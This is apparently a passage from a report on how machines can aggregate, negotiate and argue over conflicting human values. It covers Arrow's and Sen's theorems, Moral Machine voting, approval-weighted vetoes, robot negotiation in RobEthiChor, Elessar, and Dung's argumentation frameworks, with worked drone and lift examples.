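A designer can run all four rules and go ahead when they agree, since the choice of rule then makes no difference. When they disagree, as they do here, the designer can check whether each winning plan still wins after small changes in the assumptions. X seems to have the best claim. It wins under the Nash rule on the original scores, under the total if the residents count double, and under the worst-off rule if the residents' scale is longer, and no party ranks it last.

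### Arrow's theorem

It would be better to have a single rule with no such drawbacks. In 1951 Arrow proved that, if the rule has only people's rankings to work with, it can't meet even a short list of mild conditions. Suppose there are more than two options and at least two people. Then no procedure for turning individual rankings into a group ranking satisfies all of the following:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
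- **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone strictly prefers *x* to *y*, the group ranking puts *x* above *y*.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else prefers.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How the group ranks *x* against *y* depends only on how each person ranks *x* against *y*.

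Majority voting breaks the condition of social ordering. Suppose one party ranks the plans W, X, Y, another ranks them X, Y, W, and a third ranks them Y, W, X. Then W beats X, X beats Y, and Y beats W, each by two votes to one. A drone that always switched to the plan a majority preferred would never settle on one.

The Borda count, which gives each plan one point for every plan ranked below it, avoids cycles but breaks independence, so an illegal plan can affect which lawful plan wins. Suppose half the residents rank five flight plans A, B, C, D, E and the other half rank them D, E, A, B, C. Counting each half as one voter, A wins with 6 points to D's 5. If an airspace closure then makes B and C illegal and they are removed, D beats A by 3 points to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about A or D. A drone that uses the Borda count should remove illegal plans before counting, and its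 operator should expect some reversals like this when the rules of the air change.

Arrow's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every possible combination of rankings. It doesn't make fair collective decisions impossible, and a particular drone may never face the combinations that cause trouble. Suppose the plans differ only in altitude, and each of three parties has a favourite altitude and likes a plan less the further it is from that altitude. Majority voting then never produces a cycle. It also never produces one with strict rankings like those in the drone example, where nobody puts X last.

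The theorem also applies only to rankings. Replacing rankings with scores can avoid its result, but scores aren't enough by themselves. The total and the worst-off rule also compare one person's scores with another's, and the Nash rule gives the fallback a special role. Relaxing the requirements on the group ranking helps less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allan Gibbard showed that if a procedure meets Arrow's other conditions but its ties need not be consistent with one another, every member of some group must hold a veto. Arrow's theorem implies that a designer can't defend a rule by claiming it meets every reasonable condition. The designer should say which condition the rule gives up and why that condition matters least for this machine.

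### Sen's liberal paradox

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen found a conflict between following unanimous preferences and respecting personal rights. He proved that no procedure for choosing on a group's behalf can do all three of these things:

- find a best option for every possible combination of individual rankings;
- put *x* above *y* whenever everyone strictly prefers *x* to *y*;
- give at least two people a protected choice each, meaning a pair of options that the group must always rank as that person does.

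Suppose a drone can take close-up pictures of one garden to look for an invasive weed. Ann dislikes cameras, but she would rather have the drone over her own garden than over that of her neighbour Ben, who has been ill. Ben wants the weed found and thinks it is more likely to be in Ann's garden.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Film neither garden | Film Ann's | Film Ben's |
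| Ben | Film Ann's | Film Ben's | Film neither garden |

Ann and Ben each have the right to decide between filming their own garden and filming neither. Ann chooses filming neither over filming her garden, and Ben chooses filming his garden over filming neither. But both prefer filming Ann's garden to filming Ben's, so every option loses to another one.

The drone can still act if its designers decide which condition to drop. For something as personal as a camera over a garden, they should usually drop unanimity. Ann's refusal then rules out filming her garden, and the drone films Ben's because he prefers that to nothing. This overrides the one thing Ann and Ben agree on. The drone could avoid that by telling Ann it is about to film Ben's garden and asking whether she wants to waive her refusal, which she may well do for Ben's sake.

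The paradox arises in this case because Ann and Ben have preferences about each other's gardens. Sen's result doesn't show that rights always interfere with collective choice. But many ethical preferences are about other people, so the paradox is more likely to arise in a system that stores them than in one that records only what people want for themselves.

### Values that share no scale

Comparing scores between people is hard, and even one person can struggle to compare different values. The residents' score of 4 for plan X already combines noise, privacy and nesting birds. If these values are incommensurable, they have no common unit in which to combine them.

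In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that people can still compare such options. Her best-known example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, but they don't seem exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly more creative Mozart would be more creative than Michelangelo, and it isn't clear that he would be. Some philosophers conclude that the two are incomparable, but Chang replies that Mozart was clearly more creative than a talentless painter, and that a long series of small improvements connects that painter to Michelangelo. She thinks it implausible that any one of those improvements could make the painter incomparable with Mozart. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

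Two flight plans might be on a par in the same way, one giving better data about the birds and the other giving the village more privacy. A common reply is that this makes no practical difference, because the drone has to fly one of them. An operator who approves 30 extra flights a year for slightly better data has traded some privacy for that data, even if no one wrote down how much privacy the data was worth.

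There is no neutral way to act, as this reply says, and that is a good reason to make operators record their trade-offs. But a choice shows only what someone gave up, which doesn't prove that they had to make that trade-off. If two plans are on a par, flying the other one next month isn't necessarily a mistake.

A machine that treats choices between plans that are on a par as completely free can still end up with a worse plan than it started with. Suppose plan Y is on a par with both plan X and X-plus, which is X with one fewer noisy pass. The drone could reasonably switch from X-plus to Y and later from Y to X, but it would then have a worse plan than X-plus. It therefore needs to keep a record of the plans it has already passed over. A designer can also replace a single weight for privacy with the whole range of weights that residents consider reasonable. If the same plan wins throughout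 the range, the drone can fly it. If not, the question should go to the residents.

Logic can be used to look for agreement without weights. For two people who make opposite choices in the earlier car-accident example, George and Ozaki suggest a weaker statement between the two views, that saving one adult and four children is at least as good as saving two adults and three children, with the three dogs left out. They call a set of such statements a middle ground. The set must be consistent, each statement must follow from what some stakeholder said, and none may directly contradict what any stakeholder said. However, they prove that a middle ground may not exist, and that there may be several that contradict one another. Even when there is only one, it may not settle the decision.

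### Letting a million people vote

The best-known attempt to build a voting rule into a machine uses data from Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18 million answers from 1.3 million people. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect each person's choices between pairs of outcomes.
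2. Use the choices to estimate how much weight the person gives to each of 23 features, such as the number of people, their age and sex, and whether they were crossing legally.
3. Average everyone's weights into one summary model.
4. When the car faces a dilemma, use the summary model to predict how voters would rank the available outcomes, and apply a voting rule.

They intended the last step only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the accident has failed and the law doesn't settle what to do. In this report's terms, the vote covers only soft ethics.

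Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, in their kind of summary model, the outcome with the highest weighted score wins under all the common voting rules. The car can therefore do one quick calculation instead of running a vote. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) later found that many rules meet similar standards in models of this type, whereas few do in ordinary elections.

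The agreement comes from the averaging and the form of the model, and the voters may still disagree as much as ever. Averaging also gives more influence to people who answer consistently, because the method assigns them weights further from zero. In an invented dilemma between passengers and pedestrians, two people favour the passengers 84% of the time, a weight of 1 each, and a third almost always favours the pedestrians, a weight of −3. If each voted as their model predicts, the passengers would get about 56% of the votes. But the average weight is −1/3, so the car would spare the pedestrians.

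Conflicts like this were rare in the Moral Machine data. Noothigattu and colleagues found that the summary model picked the same winner as votes sampled from the individual models in 98.2% of cases with two outcomes and 95.1% of cases with ten. This shows that averaging loses little, but not that the individual models were right. Nobody could check them against what 1.3 million people would actually have chosen. In a simulation, a system with 30 answers from each voter picked the right winner 84.3% of the time, and Moral Machine had only about 14 per person.

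They acknowledge that visitors may have been poorly informed or hasty, but expect much of the resulting noise to cancel out. Averaging over many visitors does cancel random errors, but it doesn't remove a prejudice that many of them share, and adding another million visitors would only make the estimate of that prejudice more precise. Hubert Etienne, in *The Dark Side of the 'Moral Machine'* (2021), goes further and argues that data from this experiment can't support conclusions about how cars ought to behave, and that computing moral decisions from votes is a mistake in principle. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving held that cars in unavoidable accidents must not distinguish between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition. Under a law with that rule, several of the 23 features would have to be removed before any votes were counted.

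The method looks more promising where the voters know the subject. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many compared up to 100 pairs of options, and the models of their preferences predicted their choices about 90% of the time. A survey drone's case is closer to the charity's than to the website's, since the drone also affects a limited number of people whom the operator could find and ask.

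### Ruling out what people won't accept

More recent work is about deciding which options a group can accept before picking a winner. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, give three reasons for a group to withhold consent from an option: too few people approve of it, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option is available.

Their preferred rule for the first two reasons is the approval-weighted veto core. Each person ranks the options and also says which ones are acceptable. A set of people S can block an option *c* if none of them finds it acceptable and

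> |S| / s > 1 − b

where |S| is the number of people in S, *s* is the number who approve of *c*, and *b* is the share of all the options that everyone in S prefers to *c*. The rule also excludes any option that nobody approves of.

Suppose each party in the drone example approves of any plan that it scores at 4 or more. Only the residents reject W, and the other two parties approve of it, so the left side is 1/2. The residents prefer two of the three plans to W, so the right side is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Because 1/2 is greater than 1/3, the residents can block W, even though it wins under both majority voting and the total. Any of the four rules can then choose between X and Y.

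This gives a small group only limited power. In the worst case for the group, where everyone else approves of the options it dislikes, 10 people out of 100 can block about 11% of the options and 40 can block two thirds. An option needs approval from at least half the voters to pass.

Dong and colleagues tested several such rules on data that included the kidney-patient surveys, Moral Machine and people's rankings of AI answers to ethical questions. They measured minority protection by how much veto power people would need to block an option. In 37 of the 60 kidney cases and 50 of the 319 cases about AI answers, a rule that accepted everything with majority approval let through options that a minority should have been able to block. In all 60 kidney cases, a rule that protected minorities without counting approvals let through an option that most voters rejected. The approval-weighted rule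 let through neither kind of option.

It always satisfied majority approval in the experiments, as Dong and colleagues had already proved it would. The experiments are more useful as evidence that the simpler rules fail often, and not just in contrived examples. However, the kidney survey hadn't asked people which patients they would find acceptable, so the approvals in that data came from a formula.

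The analysis also assumes that people answer truthfully, but the drone example shows why they might not. Dong and colleagues add a further filter for the third reason. It removes any option that someone rejects if everyone approves of another option. If the residents claim that 5 is the lowest score they can accept, only Y has everyone's approval. The filter then removes X, and the residents get their favourite plan by overstating their minimum score.

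### Testing the rule in a working system

Some AI systems have no explicit decision rule, because they learn how to respond to people's preferences during training. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose treating any such system as a voting rule, with the stakeholders' stated preferences as the votes and the system's output as the winner. Engineers can then measure how often it breaks the conditions that theorists use to judge voting rules. One of these is that nobody should get a worse result by stating a preference than by staying silent. The system fails another test if all the stakeholders prefer the output it would have produced had it ignored everybody.

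They haven't run these tests on a real system. They also warn that one standard condition, equal treatment of all voters, may not suit AI, because a decision can affect some stakeholders much more than others. A system that ignores every stakeholder's preferences would also meet that condition.

Bachmann and colleagues think that complex collective decisions are typically infeasible while a system is running, so people have to agree on principles beforehand. This partly conflicts with Autili and colleagues' proposal to settle ethical disagreements at runtime. A computer can apply any of the four rules to three sets of scores almost instantly, but gathering informed preferences takes much longer. Each season, the drone's operator could collect the scores and agree on a rule, a fallback and any vetoes. The drone would then apply them to whichever plans are lawful on a given day.

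A drone also makes the same kind of choice many times, and a rule that looks fair once may let the same people lose on every flight. Bachmann and colleagues suggest checking results over time, for instance whether a group that makes up a third of the stakeholders influences at least a third of the decisions. The drone could give the residents that share by flying Y on four flights out of 12 and W on the other eight, but they would be worse off than if it always flew X, the compromise. Their average score would be about 2.3 instead of 4, while the agency and the operator would each average about 7.7.

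## Can machines negotiate ethical disagreements on people's behalf?

Two robots that reach the same lift at the same moment, each guiding a passenger in a wheelchair, have a few seconds at most to decide who goes first, whereas a drone's operator can spend a season collecting scores and agreeing on a rule. The passengers may never have met, the lift holds only one wheelchair, and either may lawfully go first. In *RobEthiChor*, Memon, Filippone and colleagues (2025) propose that the robots settle the matter by exchanging offers on their passengers' behalf. The researchers know of no earlier system that negotiates from people's ethical profiles, and they have tried theirs on real robots.

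### How the robots exchange offers

Each user fills in an ethical profile on a phone app, usually well before it is needed. The profile lists dispositions, such as "give precedence to injured people", and the user grades each one by how much it matters in a particular place. The user also ticks the conditions that currently apply to them, such as "injured" or "elderly", and each condition activates the matching disposition. In the main example, Alice is an athlete with a leg injury. Her grades are:

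| Give precedence to people who are... | Airport | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| elderly | 2 | 2 |
| injured | 3 | 4 |
| in an emergency | 5 | 5 |
| travelling with a pet | 2 | – |
| seriously ill | – | 3 |

A grade applies to everyone, so Alice's 3 for injured people covers herself as well as any injured stranger.

The robots negotiate only when they detect that both need something only one of them can use. An offer names the task, here taking the lift, and discloses some of the sender's user's conditions. The first offer discloses one condition and each later offer adds another, starting with those the sender's user grades highest. The receiving robot evaluates the offer with its own user's grades:

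> U = G(conditions disclosed in the offer) − G(all of the receiving user's own conditions)

G adds up the receiving user's grades for the conditions in the brackets. The robot then takes the first of these steps that applies:

1. If U is greater than 0, it accepts, and the sender's user goes first.
2. If it has an offer left to make, it refuses and sends that offer.
3. If it has none left but the other robot made a real offer, it sends an empty one and keeps listening.
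4. If it has none left and receives an empty offer, it quits.

The exchange always ends, because each robot can make only as many offers as its user has conditions. If neither robot accepts, both use a fallback such as first come, first served. Memon and colleagues describe this as resorting to hard ethics, though first come, first served is usually a custom or a house rule rather than a law. A robot's ordinary controller can also overrule the negotiation at any stage, for example in an emergency.

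### Alice, Bob and the lift

Bob is elderly and his flight is about to board. His robot makes the first offer, which discloses only his age. Alice grades elderly people at 2 and her own injury at 3, so U = 2 − 3 = −1 and her robot refuses. (Memon and colleagues print this sum as 2 − 4 = −2, in the 2026 journal version too. Alice's grade for injured people is 4 in the hospital but 3 at the airport, so this is probably a slip, and it doesn't affect the outcome.)

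Alice's robot replies that she is injured. Memon and colleagues give Bob's two conditions a total of 7, and a single condition can't score more than 5, so Bob's robot refuses. It has also learned that his gate has changed, and its second offer adds that Bob is in an emergency. Now U = 2 + 5 − 3 = 4. Alice's robot accepts, Bob takes the lift, and Alice waits for the next one.

This procedure has a clear advantage over adding up scores because it compares Alice's grades only with each other, so they don't need to be comparable with anyone else's. If she multiplied all her grades by 10, her robot would accept and refuse the same offers. Memon and colleagues call the method utilitarian, but a utilitarian would add up what both people stand to gain and would always reach an answer. RobEthiChor lets someone go first only if the other person's own values favour it, and otherwise follows the order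 of the queue. This may be easier to defend than a utilitarian decision to the person who has to wait.

If both people are generous, the robot that makes the first offer wins the lift for its user. Suppose Alice graded elderly people at 4 and injured people at 2, while Bob did the reverse. Each robot would accept the other's first offer. The result seems harmless, since each user thinks the other should go first.

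### Adding up needs

A bigger problem is that many small needs can outweigh a serious one. Suppose Carol is in hospital for an urgent scan, which she grades at 5. She meets Dan, who is elderly, anxious and not a native speaker, and she grades each of those conditions at 2. Dan's total is 6, so Carol's robot gives way, even though she thinks an urgent scan matters far more than any of Dan's needs. The result also depends on how finely the designers divide conditions. In the tests, "pregnant" and "prenatal care" were separate conditions, so a user who ticked both could get points for two closely related needs.

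An earlier design could have avoided Carol's problem. In *Don't You Agree with My Ethics? Let's Negotiate!*, Memon, Scoccia and colleagues (2023) imagined two self-driving cars, both carrying passengers with an emergency, competing for the nearest parking space at a hospital. Each passenger's profile listed principles in order of importance, without grades. They suggested several tactics for using the list. One gives priority to the most important principles, so Carol's scan would outweigh any number of lesser needs. Another tries to satisfy as many principles as possible, which brings back Carol's problem. If every option violated some principle, the car would violate the least important. They had not yet built the system. Strict ordering also can't express the view that two moderate needs together matter more than one slightly greater need.

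The better solution for Carol is to keep her scan out of the negotiation. How soon a hospital treats someone is a clinical decision, and it shouldn't depend on how another patient once graded urgent scans. The hospital can make clinical priority a fixed rule and let the robots negotiate only between patients with equal priority.

### Is this negotiation?

Unlike people in ordinary bargaining, RobEthiChor's robots don't make concessions or exchange things. Each robot asks for the same thing in every offer, and the grades stay fixed throughout. Unless both users are willing to give way, the robots would get the same result by sending all their conditions at once and doing two subtractions. The rounds serve only to limit what each user reveals.

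How much privacy the rounds protect depends on how close the decision is. Memon and colleagues also tested a second, more detailed version of Alice and Bob, in which Alice is pregnant as well as injured and Bob has recently had a fall. At the hospital, their robots want to use the same narrow corridor. Suppose prenatal care and Bob's age-related illness both count as general medical needs. Bob's grades then give these totals:

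| Alice's conditions | Bob's grade | Bob's conditions | Bob's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured | 3 | Elderly | 1 |
| Pregnant | 3 | Injured | 3 |
| Prenatal care | 4 | Non-native speaker | 2 |
| Emotional distress | 3 | Emotional distress | 3 |
| Crowd stress | 1 | Age-related illness | 4 |
| **Total** | **14** | **Total** | **13** |

Bob's robot gives way by a single point, which matches the result Memon and colleagues report. But for Alice to go first down the corridor, her robot has to disclose all five of her conditions to a stranger's robot, including that she is pregnant and in distress. If she kept her pregnancy private by leaving the two related conditions out of the app, her total under her own grades would fall from 17 to 10. Bob's conditions are worth 16 to her, so her robot would give way to him instead.

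Memon and colleagues reply that users may withhold any condition, that the profiles themselves never leave the robots, and that the robots delete the offers afterwards. These safeguards are useful, but the offers still reveal part of the profile. A robot first discloses the conditions its user grades highest, so the other robot can infer the user's ranking from the order. *PACCART* (2023), a paper on software that negotiates who may see shared content, notes that the wording of an offer can easily reveal a user's privacy constraints. Memon and colleagues suggest that encryption methods that compute on hidden data could help. With these, the robots might learn only who goes first, and the rounds would no longer be necessary.

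### What the tests established

Memon and colleagues invented ten people, drew up a profile for each from 17 dispositions and 27 possible conditions, and paired them in all 45 ways. Two small wheeled robots negotiated for each pair four times in an airport setting and four times in a hospital setting, for a total of 180 runs per setting. They agreed in 77.8% of the airport runs and 73.3% of the hospital runs. The average negotiation took 0.67 seconds, and the longest took just over a second.

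Each pair got the same result in all four runs, whichever robot began, so the percentages represent 35 and 33 pairs out of 45, and the repeated runs show only that the software is consistent. For 16 pairs, the result differed between the airport and the hospital because people had graded the same needs differently in the two places. This is good evidence that the robots can switch profiles when the setting changes.

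The agreement rate reflects the invented people more than the method. If Memon and colleagues had invented ten selfless people, the robots would have agreed every time, and if all ten had been selfish, the robots would never have agreed. They also point out that the narrow range of grades may have lowered the rate, since it leaves little difference between offers.

They also compared every result with the one they expected, and all of them matched. Two researchers had independently worked out the expected results by hand. Both used the same profiles and conditions as the robots, so, as in the tests of the rehabilitation robot, the match shows only that the software follows its instructions, not that a real Alice would accept waiting for the next lift. Memon and colleagues acknowledge that they had no profiles from real users, and they plan experiments to find out whether people accept the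 system.

In a further test with randomly generated users, the number of dispositions in a profile made little difference to the delay, but each extra condition can add another round of messages. The robots took about three seconds on average with 25 conditions per user, and 11.5 seconds with 100. The invented people had at most eight conditions each, so speed is unlikely to be a problem at a lift.

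### Someone who never gives way

RobEthiChor works well if everyone fills in the app honestly, but it gives them little reason to. Suppose Alice grades everything at 0. Every offer and all her own conditions are then worth 0 to her, so U is always 0. Her robot accepts only if U is greater than 0, so it never gives way. It still discloses her injury, and if Bob grades generously, his robot lets her go first. If he doesn't, the dispute goes to the queue, where she loses nothing by having refused. A user who cares only about getting the lift can never do better than with this profile.

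Raising the lowest possible grade to 1 would help a little. A selfish user could still give her own conditions 5 and everyone else's 1, and she would then give way only to somebody with a long list of needs. Collecting grades well in advance could also help, because people don't yet know which conditions they will have on the day. Someone who might be injured or late next year has a reason to grade both needs fairly. But people already know their age and chronic illnesses, and the app lets them change their grades later.

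Memon and colleagues describe the negotiation as collaborative, not adversarial, and offer no defence against this kind of profile. Their assumption may be reasonable in a hospital, where many people would be ashamed to push ahead of a sicker patient. It is riskier with an app, because nobody sees the grades and advice on the best settings could spread quickly. Once enough people used the selfish profile, generous users would notice that they were always the ones waiting and would have a reason to change their own grades. Eventually every dispute would go to the queue, making the negotiation pointless.

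### False claims of need

Users can also lie about their conditions. If Bob has plenty of time but claims an emergency, Alice's robot counts the claim as 5 points and Bob gets the lift. Lying can also help the user who receives an offer, because the receiving robot counts all of its user's conditions from the first round, including any it hasn't disclosed. If Alice falsely claimed an emergency, her total would rise from 3 to 8, and her robot would refuse even Bob's honest offer of 7.

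Some claims are easy to check. The app scans boarding cards and the robot tracks the flight, so an airport could require the airline's records to confirm an emergency before accepting it. But users tick "injured" or "anxious" themselves, and the procedure doesn't require proof. Memon and colleagues treat security as outside the scope of their work and say that a real product would need existing security methods. Encryption wouldn't solve this problem, because it doesn't check whether a claim is true.

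Asking for proof also has drawbacks. A doctor's certificate would stop most lies about injuries, but people with conditions that are hard to document would lose priority, and everyone else would have to share medical records with an airport. A less intrusive approach is to have an organisation that already knows the facts confirm them. An airline, for instance, could confirm that a passenger asked for wheelchair assistance without saying why. Penalties for false claims would also require a record of who claimed what, but RobEthiChor deletes the offers after each negotiation.

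### More people and more to share

RobEthiChor handles two robots at a time. Memon and colleagues plan to extend it to larger groups and say that this makes negotiation considerably more complex. One might try letting every pair of robots negotiate, but the results can go round in a circle. Suppose Ann is injured, Ben is elderly and Cal is late, and they grade these needs as follows:

| | Injured | Elderly | Late |
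|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (injured) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben (elderly) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cal (late) | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Ann gives way to Ben, Ben gives way to Cal, and Cal gives way to Ann. Whoever goes first must overtake someone they would give way to. The same kind of cycle can cause problems in majority voting, and the robots would need an extra rule to break it.

The order of speaking also matters more in larger groups. *The Jiminy Advisor* (2018), which describes a machine that combines the norms of several stakeholders, warns that a user who states their norms last, knowing everyone else's, may gain an unfair advantage. People in a group negotiation could gain the same advantage by changing their grades or conditions after seeing the early offers. Locking everyone's grades and conditions before the first offer would prevent this.

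A different difficulty arises when robots compete for several resources. RobEthiChor can cover more than one task in an offer and adds up their grades, but each offer asks for all the contested tasks together. If two robots need both a lift and a charging point, one user may care mostly about the lift and the other about the charging point. The obvious solution is for each robot to take the resource its user cares about more, but neither robot can propose this.

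The survey drone needs this kind of flexibility because the parties can't take turns with a flight plan as they could with a shared resource, and the best compromise may be X, which is nobody's favourite. To negotiate over plans, programs would need to make offers that name a plan and lower their demands step by step. Suppose one program represents the residents, who want Y, and another represents the operator, who wants W. If both lower their demands at the same pace, they meet at X. But the operator's program could hold out for W until just before the deadline, a tactic known as Boulware, while the residents' program gives way early, a tactic known as Conceder. If the residents would rather have W than no agreement, the drone then flies W, their least favourite plan. Memon and colleagues mention both tactics as possible additions to their system, but these tactics would let one side win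 because its program held out longer, which has nothing to do with ethics.

Deadlines could have the same effect. RobEthiChor does not currently account for time, but Memon and colleagues suggest that as a deadline approaches, a robot could disclose everything at once, accept a worse offer or quit. If robots accepted worse offers near deadlines taken from their users' timetables, Bob's robot would give way more readily because he is late, even though his lateness is his best claim to the lift.

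### Weighing everyone's values without bargaining

A single program can also gather everyone's values and choose for them, which avoids most of the problems with offers. In *Elessar*, Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020) designed such a program and illustrated it with a phone app that shares its user's location. Frank, a student, is visiting Times Square with his uncle Harold. Frank enjoys sharing his location and has promised his mother, Grace, to keep her informed. Harold cares a great deal about privacy and has told Frank not to share his location publicly.

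The program records how well each option serves four values for each person (pleasure, privacy, recognition and security) and how much weight the person gives each value. It then measures the loss on each value compared with the best option available. In the example, the losses are:

| Who sees the location | Frank's loss | Harold's loss | Total (S) | Largest loss on any one value (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
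| Everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Common friends | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Only Grace | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

A low total is good for the group, and a low R means that no single value suffers badly. The program rescales both from 0 (the best option) to 1 (the worst) and combines them:

> Q = k × (rescaled S) + (1 − k) × (rescaled R)

The app chooses the option with the lowest Q. With k at 0.5, Q is 0.5 for telling everyone, 1 for telling common friends and 0.17 for telling only Grace, so the app tells only Grace. If k were above 0.75, the total would count for more and the app would tell everyone.

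Ajmeri and colleagues, following Rawls, present R as a safeguard for the worst-off person, but the formula compares losses on single values rather than each person's total loss. If the app tells only Grace, Frank loses 2 on pleasure, 2 on recognition and 1 on security, and R counts only one of the 2s. His total loss of 5 is more than Harold loses under any option, so if R compared total losses, the app would tell everyone. Few people would want that, because Harold has forbidden it, and a person's refusal seems a better reason to protect his privacy than a formula that splits up Frank's losses. But Elessar doesn't enforce such prohibitions, and it allows a program to break a social norm when norms or values conflict.

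Ajmeri and colleagues tested Elessar in a simulated society of 580 programs, based on the privacy attitudes and choices of 58 university students. They compared it with following only the phone owner's values, always choosing the most private option, and taking the majority's choice. Elessar had the best average score, 1.305 against 1.276 for majority choice. The difference was much greater for the worst-off person in each interaction, who scored −0.568 on average with Elessar and −1.138 with the best of the other methods. Always choosing the most private option did worst on both measures, even in a society where most people were cautious about privacy. The researchers calculated the scores from numbers they had assigned to each person's values, so this test, like RobEthiChor's, does not show whether real users would be satisfied.

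Misreporting is a problem even without bargaining. Harold gives his privacy a weight of 4. Telling only Grace where he is wins outright if the weight is above 3, but with a weight of 2, the app would have told everyone. Someone who cares only moderately about privacy therefore has a reason to claim to care a lot. Ajmeri and colleagues warn that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones, partly as an unavoidable consequence of ethics. They think social sanctions and some equivalent of guilt may help.

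*ELVIRA* (Mosca and Such, 2021) applies a similar approach to group photos, where friends disagree about who should see a picture they all appear in. Each person has a software agent that scores the possible audiences by both what the person gains and which values the choice promotes, such as making others happy. The uploader's agent adds up the scores and explains the result. In a user study, people found ELVIRA's solutions more acceptable than those of existing methods and its explanations more satisfactory. Two user studies in *An Explainable Assistant for Multiuser Privacy* (2022) also suggest that people would be more satisfied with the assistant's recommendations.

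Unlike RobEthiChor's tests and Elessar's simulation, these studies asked people for their opinions. But adding up scores requires comparing them between people, which RobEthiChor avoids. ELVIRA also measures part of a person's gain by adding up the contacts who would see the photo, so someone with many close friends can produce larger scores and have more influence. And according to *PACCART*, ELVIRA can't conceal people's preferences, because its agents share the same knowledge and one of them resolves the conflict for all. Friends who post photos together may not mind this, but strangers at an airport have more reason to keep their preferences private.

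### Language models as negotiators

RobEthiChor's users can mention only the conditions that designers have put in the app. A language model could explain in ordinary words that Bob's gate has moved, or propose that he take the lift while a member of staff brings Alice a chair. It could also suggest splitting the lift and the charging point. But a program that can discuss any topic can also reveal information that should stay private, and it can try to get information out of the other side.

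*MAGPIE* (2025), a dataset for testing how well language-model agents protect private information, shows what this might involve. Each agent gets a task, public and private facts, and a measure of success, and the agents have ten rounds to reach a consensus. In one set of instructions, an agent earns five extra points if it extracts private figures from the others and loses five for every question it ignores. This is far less friendly than the collaboration Memon and colleagues assume, but it may be closer to what would happen if companies competed to sell the assistant that gets its owner served first. If the other side kept asking why Alice needed the lift, her robot could no longer count on revealing one condition at a time.

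*PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that serve several users, compares multi-agent systems with a single agent. It counts a run as a failure if the system leaks something inappropriate, shows information to an agent that shouldn't see it, or fails to gather information it needs. *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes limiting such leaks with a coordinator that collects only the minimum output from each agent and never sees the data behind it. To preserve a plurality of views, it recommends a separate design in which agents deliberate as equals. A good negotiator must keep secrets and finish the task, but an agent could do both and still make a deal its user would never have accepted. Researchers would have to show users the agreements made on their behalf to find out whether they accept them.

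Language models may make negotiation more unfair, because a more capable model might argue better for its owner, and the person with the cheaper assistant would then wait longer for reasons unrelated to need. RobEthiChor avoids this by scoring offers with fixed arithmetic, so an offer is worth the same however well a robot presents it. A reasonable compromise would be to let a language model help people describe their needs and find possible trades, while a simple published rule determines which offers to accept.

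Some decisions should also go back to the people concerned. Memon and colleagues let users take over from their robots, but point out that some can't or don't want to negotiate in person because they speak different languages, feel shy or sit in separate vehicles. Such users could still answer a question from their own robot. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) holds that an agent making privacy decisions should ask its user whenever the user's earlier decisions don't provide enough information. The same rule would suit negotiations with close results. Bob's robot gave way in the corridor by a margin of one point out of 14, based on grades he might have set differently on another day. The robot could ask whether he minds letting an injured woman go first, which would take him a few seconds to answer and wouldn't require mentioning that she is pregnant.

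## Can reasons settle what votes and bargaining cannot?

Suppose a resident gives plan W a score of 1 because she thinks the drone will film her bedroom, but its camera points straight down. A vote counts her score and a negotiating program uses it to bargain for her, but neither reveals her mistake. Anyone who asked for her reason could show her the footage, and she might change her score. Some disagreements remain even when everyone has the facts right, and then somebody has to judge which reasons are better.

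### Arguments, attacks and accepted sets

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a method for working out which arguments survive a debate. It needs only a list of the arguments and a list of which ones attack which. Take this debate about plan W:

- **A:** The drone should fly W, because W gives the best data on the birds.
- **B:** The drone should not fly W, because a low pass scares the birds off their eggs.
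- **C:** The eggs have hatched and the birds have left their nests.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. A set of arguments is conflict-free if none of its members attacks another. It defends an argument if it contains a reply to every attack on that argument. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members, so someone could hold all of these views together and answer every objection to them. The set {A} is not admissible, because it contains no reply to B. The set {A, C} is admissible. No admissible set contains B, because no argument here attacks C. The largest admissible sets are called preferred extensions. The only one here is {A, C}, so the drone flies W.

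Now add another argument:

- **D:** The drone should not fly W, because W intrudes on the village.

A and D attack each other, so there are two preferred extensions, {A, C} and {C, D}. The debate has settled that the nests are empty, but not whether data or privacy should prevail. A more cautious standard, the grounded extension, starts with the arguments that no other argument attacks and adds only those they defend. It contains only C, which isn't enough to determine what the drone should do.

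### The Jiminy Advisor

The full version of *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2023) applies this theory to clashes between stakeholders. Each stakeholder supplies norms in advance. These norms impose duties, grant permissions, or state what counts as what, for instance that a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there. A program then applies the norms to the facts to build arguments. A permission defeats a duty, since otherwise it could not work as an exception, while two conflicting duties start with equal priority.

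In the main example, a smart speaker overhears signs of a serious danger to society. The stakeholders' norms produce four duties:

| Duty | Whose norm | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the law | The law's | Protect privacy |
| Protect users' privacy | The household's | Obey the law; report the danger; collect data |
| Report the danger | The household's | None |
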